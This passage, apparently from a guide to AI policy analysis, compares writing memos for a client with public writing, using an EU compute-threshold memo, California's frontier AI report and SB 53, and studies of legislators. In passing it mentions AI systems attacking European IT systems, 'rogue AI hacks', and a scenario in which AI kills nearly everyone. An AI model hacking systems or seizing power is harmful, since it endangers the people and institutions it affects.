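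- **The change would look like a retreat.** Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully after AI systems attacked European IT systems this year. Critics may also point out that a higher threshold would release Mistral Large 2, a French model that Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The best reply is to screen Mistral's models on the same terms as everyone else's and to publish the results.
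- **Compute is too crude a measure.** CERRE (2025), a think tank, criticises the Act's thresholds as one-dimensional. This is a fair point, and it favours designation, which can take other evidence into account.
- **Companies report their own compute.** The open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10²⁵, and its estimates from test scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission would need this capacity whichever option it chose.

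The next steps need names and dates. The evaluation unit could screen the 40 models in January, and the lawyers could draft the delegated act in February. The AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the Act, expects to meet in early March, and the client could present the screening results and the draft there. After the Commission adopts the act, the Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by another three, so the new threshold probably wouldn't apply before the summer.

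### Three openings for the same finding

The opening of a forum post might be:

> I think the EU should raise its compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if it also designates dangerous smaller models one by one (70% confident). This depends mostly on my guess that about five of the 40 models between the current and proposed thresholds are dangerous, and I'd love to hear from anyone with a better estimate.

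A think-tank report might begin:

> The EU's rules for the most capable AI models depend on a compute threshold from 2023, which a growing number of models now exceed. This report compares three options and recommends that the European Commission raise the threshold while designating high-risk smaller models individually.

And the decision memo:

> You should advise the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and designate dangerous smaller models case by case. We need your agreement by 15 January to get a draft to the AI Board in March. The change would cut the unit's caseload from about 70 models to 34, but we would probably miss one dangerous model.

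The forum post leaves out the deadline and the unit's workload, which few of its readers could do anything about, but includes the weakest number and a request for help with it. The think-tank version leaves out the author's doubt and the recommendation's downside, so a reader could finish the opening without learning that there was a trade-off. The memo has no history of the threshold and doesn't explain what FLOP are, because the client knows. It also leaves out how the analyst reached the numbers, so anyone who wanted to challenge them would need the appendix.

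### Common failures

Many drafts end with a list of options and no recommendation. Some clients want only the trade-offs, but often the analyst has avoided choosing, which is the hardest part of the work. In this example, a memo that called all three options "worth considering" would not help the head of unit choose among them.

Too many caveats have a similar effect. If every number has one, the client can't tell that the guess about five dangerous models matters far more than the compliance cost. A good rule is to put an uncertainty in the memo if it could change the client's choice, and in the appendix if it couldn't.

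A recommendation can also be clear and still fail what Bardach calls the "twenty-dollar-bill test". The name comes from an old joke about an economist who won't believe there is a twenty-dollar bill on the pavement, because somebody would already have picked it up. The test is to ask why nobody has adopted the proposal if it is so good. Here, governments and experts had been asking for a new threshold since at least July 2025. The Commission may have feared looking weak on safety, or may have had nobody to run a designation process. Since August it has had the power to demand information from providers, which makes screening more practical. But if the obstacle is staff, the analyst has to find the four screeners before sending the memo.

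Bardach's other check is to explain the answer in a minute to an imaginary Grandma Bessie, who is intelligent but doesn't follow politics. The analyst might tell her that Europe does extra safety checks on the biggest AI models, that there will soon be too many for 36 people to check properly, and that they should concentrate on the very biggest and any smaller ones that look dangerous. She would probably ask how they'd know which ones look dangerous, and the analyst should have an answer ready.

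## When writing for a client works better, and when it does not

The simplest argument for writing for a client is that clients sometimes put the advice into law. In autumn 2018 a Princeton policy workshop was studying the public option, a government-sponsored alternative to private health insurance. According to Princeton SPIA, the Washington State legislature asked the students to publish their report early so legislators could use it while working out the details of a public option for the state. The bill that passed included several of the students' recommendations. Arizona used another workshop's report to help carry out changes to Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. Minnesota put parts of a report on the Affordable Care Act into its own report to the legislature.

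Schools advertise their successes, and Princeton SPIA doesn't say how many workshop reports clients ignored. The Washington case is still better evidence than a client's thanks would be, because the legislature asked for the findings before the students had published them. The case also shows how a client's timetable can shape the work. Anything the students couldn't establish before the debate on the bill would have been of little use to legislators, even if it mattered a great deal to patients ten years later.

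### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. He objected that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He then asked three experts to report on how the state should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

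In June 2025, the working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill but set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had already introduced a successor, SB 53. Three weeks after the final report, his office announced amendments that drew on it (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill in September. Readers can trace what happened to the main recommendations using the analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote for legislators.

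| Recommendation in the report | Is it in SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices and risk assessments | Yes. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Yes. Developers have 15 days to report, and members of the public can also report |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Partly. It protects employees who work on safety risks, but a late amendment removed contractors |
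| Thresholds should be easy to update | Partly. A state department suggests changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |
| Independent evaluators should assess risks | Mostly not. A late amendment removed audits that would have started in 2030, so developers only disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Outside researchers who test models should have legal protection | No |
| Thresholds should not depend on compute alone or on the developer's size | No. The basic duties apply above 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier ones only if the developer also has over $500 million in revenue |

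Legislators used the report. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with it. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) names the report in its findings. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor Newsom's office, 2025) describes the law as building on the report's recommendations.

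It is much harder to show that the law would have been different without the report. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections and public safety records, so Wiener could have reused those ideas anyway. New York's legislature passed a bill with safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reporting in the same year, and Newsom's experts weren't advising New York. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that it and other developers already did much of what the bill required.

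Lobbying by the technology industry also shaped the bill and weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Besides dropping the audits, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic praised the bill for following the working group's phrase "trust but verify", while business associations that wanted amendments cited the group's warning that small developers can build dangerous models.

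The report may have had its largest effect on Newsom, who had vetoed one bill for its lack of evidence and could now sign another that drew on experts he had chosen. If so, it mattered who requested and wrote the report, as well as what was in it.

Adoption doesn't guarantee a good result either. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law, SB 53, did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, which Wiener called a mistake. An analyst who counted SB 53 as a success when Newsom signed it might have had to reconsider within a year.

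The California case also bears on a common objection to client work, that the analyst inherits the client's view of what matters. Bommasani and colleagues covered only frontier models because that was how they understood Newsom's request, and they left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. Several people who commented on the draft wanted more about work and the labour economy. But a narrow request also makes a report easier to finish, and this one took nine months. The report lists what it omits, so readers could tell that leaving out jobs wasn't a judgement that they didn't matter, and other researchers were free to write about jobs for the public. The objection is more serious when neither the client nor the analyst notices that something is missing.

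The other objection is that confidential advice escapes criticism. The working group avoided this by publishing a draft in March 2025, which drew more than 60 responses. Commenters complained that the chapter on incidents didn't define an incident precisely, disagreed about compute thresholds, and doubted that the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. If a client insists on privacy, the analyst can ask to show the draft to two or three outside specialists, and can publish a version without the confidential facts once the client has decided. Criticism of the public version comes too late to correct the original advice, but it can improve what the analyst tells the next client.

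### Advocates, briefings and emails

Jason Green-Lowe, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, thinks the field produces far more analysis than it delivers to anyone with power. In 2025 Green-Lowe went through the websites of US organisations that favour some kind of AI governance, sorted their staff by job title, and counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. After allowing for researchers who do some advocacy, the ratio was still almost three to one.

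Green-Lowe inferred that many researchers should become advocates and that most of the rest should work on specific laws. The argument depends on how many steps separate a piece of work from a change in AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, lobbying for it is one, drafting it is two, and commenting on a proposal is three. Arguing about where to set a FLOP threshold is therefore three steps away, and it achieves nothing unless other people take the remaining steps. Writing for a client reduces the number of steps, because the same argument can go in a memo directly to the official who is drafting the bill and can use it.

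The ratio is weaker evidence than it may appear. It is based on job titles and doesn't measure how much an extra advocate would achieve compared with an extra researcher. An analyst writing memos for a state agency would probably count as a researcher. Green-Lowe also ran an advocacy group that was short of money, so had an interest in the conclusion.

At Green-Lowe's meetings in Washington in December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. At another in April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Someone had to meet with these offices, but a good public explainer would have given them this information just as well as a commissioned analysis.

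An experiment in a state legislature found that briefing legislators in person can change what they do. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, worked with a staff member of the legislature's Veterans Caucus. Zelizer chose bills about veterans at random, and the staffer briefed legislators on them one-on-one, using nonpartisan technical research. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators would normally have cosponsored a bill, about 16 would do so after a briefing.

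One of the bills had a drafting flaw, and the staffer criticised the bill in the briefing. Legislators who heard that briefing became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. But briefings also polarised the legislature, persuading only members who were already inclined to support a bill. They worked best when the staffer and the legislator were similar.

That last result supports another objection to client work, that access matters more than quality. The Swift Centre, which ran the memo-writing competition, makes this objection to established think tanks. It cites Britain's Centre for Policy Studies, which has written the same kind of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in power. The objection applies to client work too, because having a client is a form of access. In Zelizer's experiment, though, the same staffer raised support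 for most of the bills and lowered it for the flawed one, so legislators were responding to the content as well as the person. If access does make people more likely to listen, it also makes bad advice more dangerous, because they are more likely to follow it.

A larger experiment tested something closer to general outreach. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned offices to receive either expert information with a fact sheet or a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only background on the think tank. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that engagement was 28% higher than in the control group for expert information and 34% higher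 for narratives, and concludes that the two worked equally well. Stressing ethics or economic competition made no difference.

The Schiffs measured link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance, but not whether anyone changed a vote or wrote a bill. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, so emails may be least useful to the offices that most need help. The result is useful to an analyst who wants a first meeting, and it suggests opening with a case rather than a fact sheet if the case is easier to remember.

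Neither experiment compared client work with public writing. A direct test would give some officials a memo about a decision they are about to make, give others a public report with the same findings, and compare what the two groups did. Until someone runs one, the case for writing for a client depends on examples like Washington's and on the common-sense point that people use advice more when it answers their question.

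Figures on how few people read official reports also don't show whether writing for a client works better. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told member countries in 2025 that one in five UN reports gets fewer than 1,000 downloads, while the top 5% get more than 5,500, the Cyprus Mail reported. The UN secretariat had produced 1,100 reports the year before. Guterres added that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it. Bodies such as the General Assembly ask for many of these reports, which therefore have a client of sorts, so the figures don't describe only general reports. A report can also succeed with few readers, for example if it has only 900 downloads but the 20 delegates negotiating a treaty read it.

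### How general writing changes policy

The strongest case for writing for general readers comes from studies of how officials use research. In the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss and colleagues interviewed government officials, many of them in mental health agencies, about how they used social science. Officials could seldom point to a study that had settled a decision. More often, research had slowly changed how they thought about their work. They picked up ideas from many studies, often secondhand from colleagues, conferences or the press, and forgot where the ideas had come from. Weiss called this "knowledge creep".

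Weiss also found that many policies have no clear moment of decision. Different offices each take a small step, and the steps eventually add up to a policy that nobody remembers choosing. The client model fits these cases poorly because it assumes that someone will consider the options and pick one. An analyst who waits for that choice may miss most of the process, while public writing can reach all the offices involved.

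One drawback of slow influence is that it is nearly impossible to disprove, so anyone whose report goes unread can hope it will matter eventually. Weiss also warned that mistaken and oversimplified ideas spread in the same way as good ones. An official who half-remembers a number from a newspaper can't ask the analyst to defend it, as a client could.

Public writing about AI has sometimes reached powerful readers quickly. "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, had no client and didn't recommend a policy. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build systems far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. The California committee's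 analysis of SB 53 also cites it, in a footnote about when human-level AI might arrive.

This doesn't show that "AI 2027" changed policy. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. But very few commissioned memos reach a vice president, and an unknown analyst could not have gotten Vance to commission the scenario. It is also a narrative, which fits the Schiffs' finding that stories engage legislators as effectively as expert information does.

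### Questions that have no client yet

Some important questions are not any government official's job to answer, as was true of GovAI's questions when it started. Today these might include how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI training, or what governments would owe AI systems if those systems could suffer. An analyst who only accepted questions from clients would not work on these until an official needed an answer by a deadline.

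Akash usually urges researchers to find an audience before they start, but makes an exception for audiences that don't exist yet. Governments that suddenly start to worry about AI may decide what to do within weeks or months, which may be too little time to do the work well. Akash also makes an exception for projects whose main purpose is to teach the researcher a subject.

California has since had a short deadline of this kind. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026) describes an executive order that Newsom issued on 18 September 2026. State agencies had until 16 November, just over eight weeks, to recommend what to do about mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown of AI models. That was too little time for anyone to develop these ideas from scratch. But SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown requirement two years earlier, and the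 working group had called outside assessment essential. Legislators cut the audits from SB 53, but the arguments for them were still public when the state returned to the question.

A deeper argument for general writing is that the field doesn't yet know what to ask clients to do. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues had produced very little agreement on which goals were beneficial. They couldn't agree, for example, on whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. A memo that persuaded a minister to speed AI up or slow it down could do harm if its writer were wrong about that, and a better memo would do more harm.

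This argument is stronger for large questions than for small ones. An analyst doesn't need a theory of how AI development should end to tell a state which companies ought to report safety tests. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, a 2022 draft report by Matthijs Maas, distinguishes between having a clear plan and having everyone agree on the same one. Maas suggests that a field could pursue several plans at once, as long as people following one don't wreck another. Some measures also suit groups with very different aims. Labour unions, AI safety organisations and Anthropic all supported SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

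Research for its own sake hasn't resolved the disagreement, either. Muehlhauser admitted that several people, himself included, had spent years trying to clarify the field's goals without much success. He advised that anyone who wanted to try should first work in a government or a leading AI company, preferably both, to learn what people there can and can't do. An analyst can also learn this from clients.

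### Doing both in sequence

The two kinds of work often depend on each other. Bommasani and colleagues used the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a public academic project that scores major developers, to show Governor Newsom how little AI companies disclosed. In 2024, the developers' average scores for openness were 47% on risks, 31% on how they reduce those risks, and 15% on their models' effects in the world. The working group could use these figures only because researchers had collected them before the governor asked.

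After Newsom signed SB 53, some of the people who had answered the governor's question continued the work in public, where they could choose their own questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Cuéllar, Singer and ten others, examines how California should implement the law and what its choices mean for other governments.

An analyst working alone can follow the same order on a smaller scale. If an official they can reach has to make a decision in the next few months, they should write the memo first, because it will be much less useful after the deadline. The public version can follow on whatever terms the analyst and client agreed at the start. If no decision is expected soon, it makes more sense to publish the analysis for specialists to criticise, and to keep a two-page version that names the likely decision-maker and can be updated in a day.

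In the threshold example, the analyst would give the official the comparison of the three wordings by the end of the month, and publish the model counts and cost estimates once the bill was public. The governor's political worries would appear only in the memo. An official in another state who had to choose a threshold the following year could start from the published numbers and work out only what was different about their own state.
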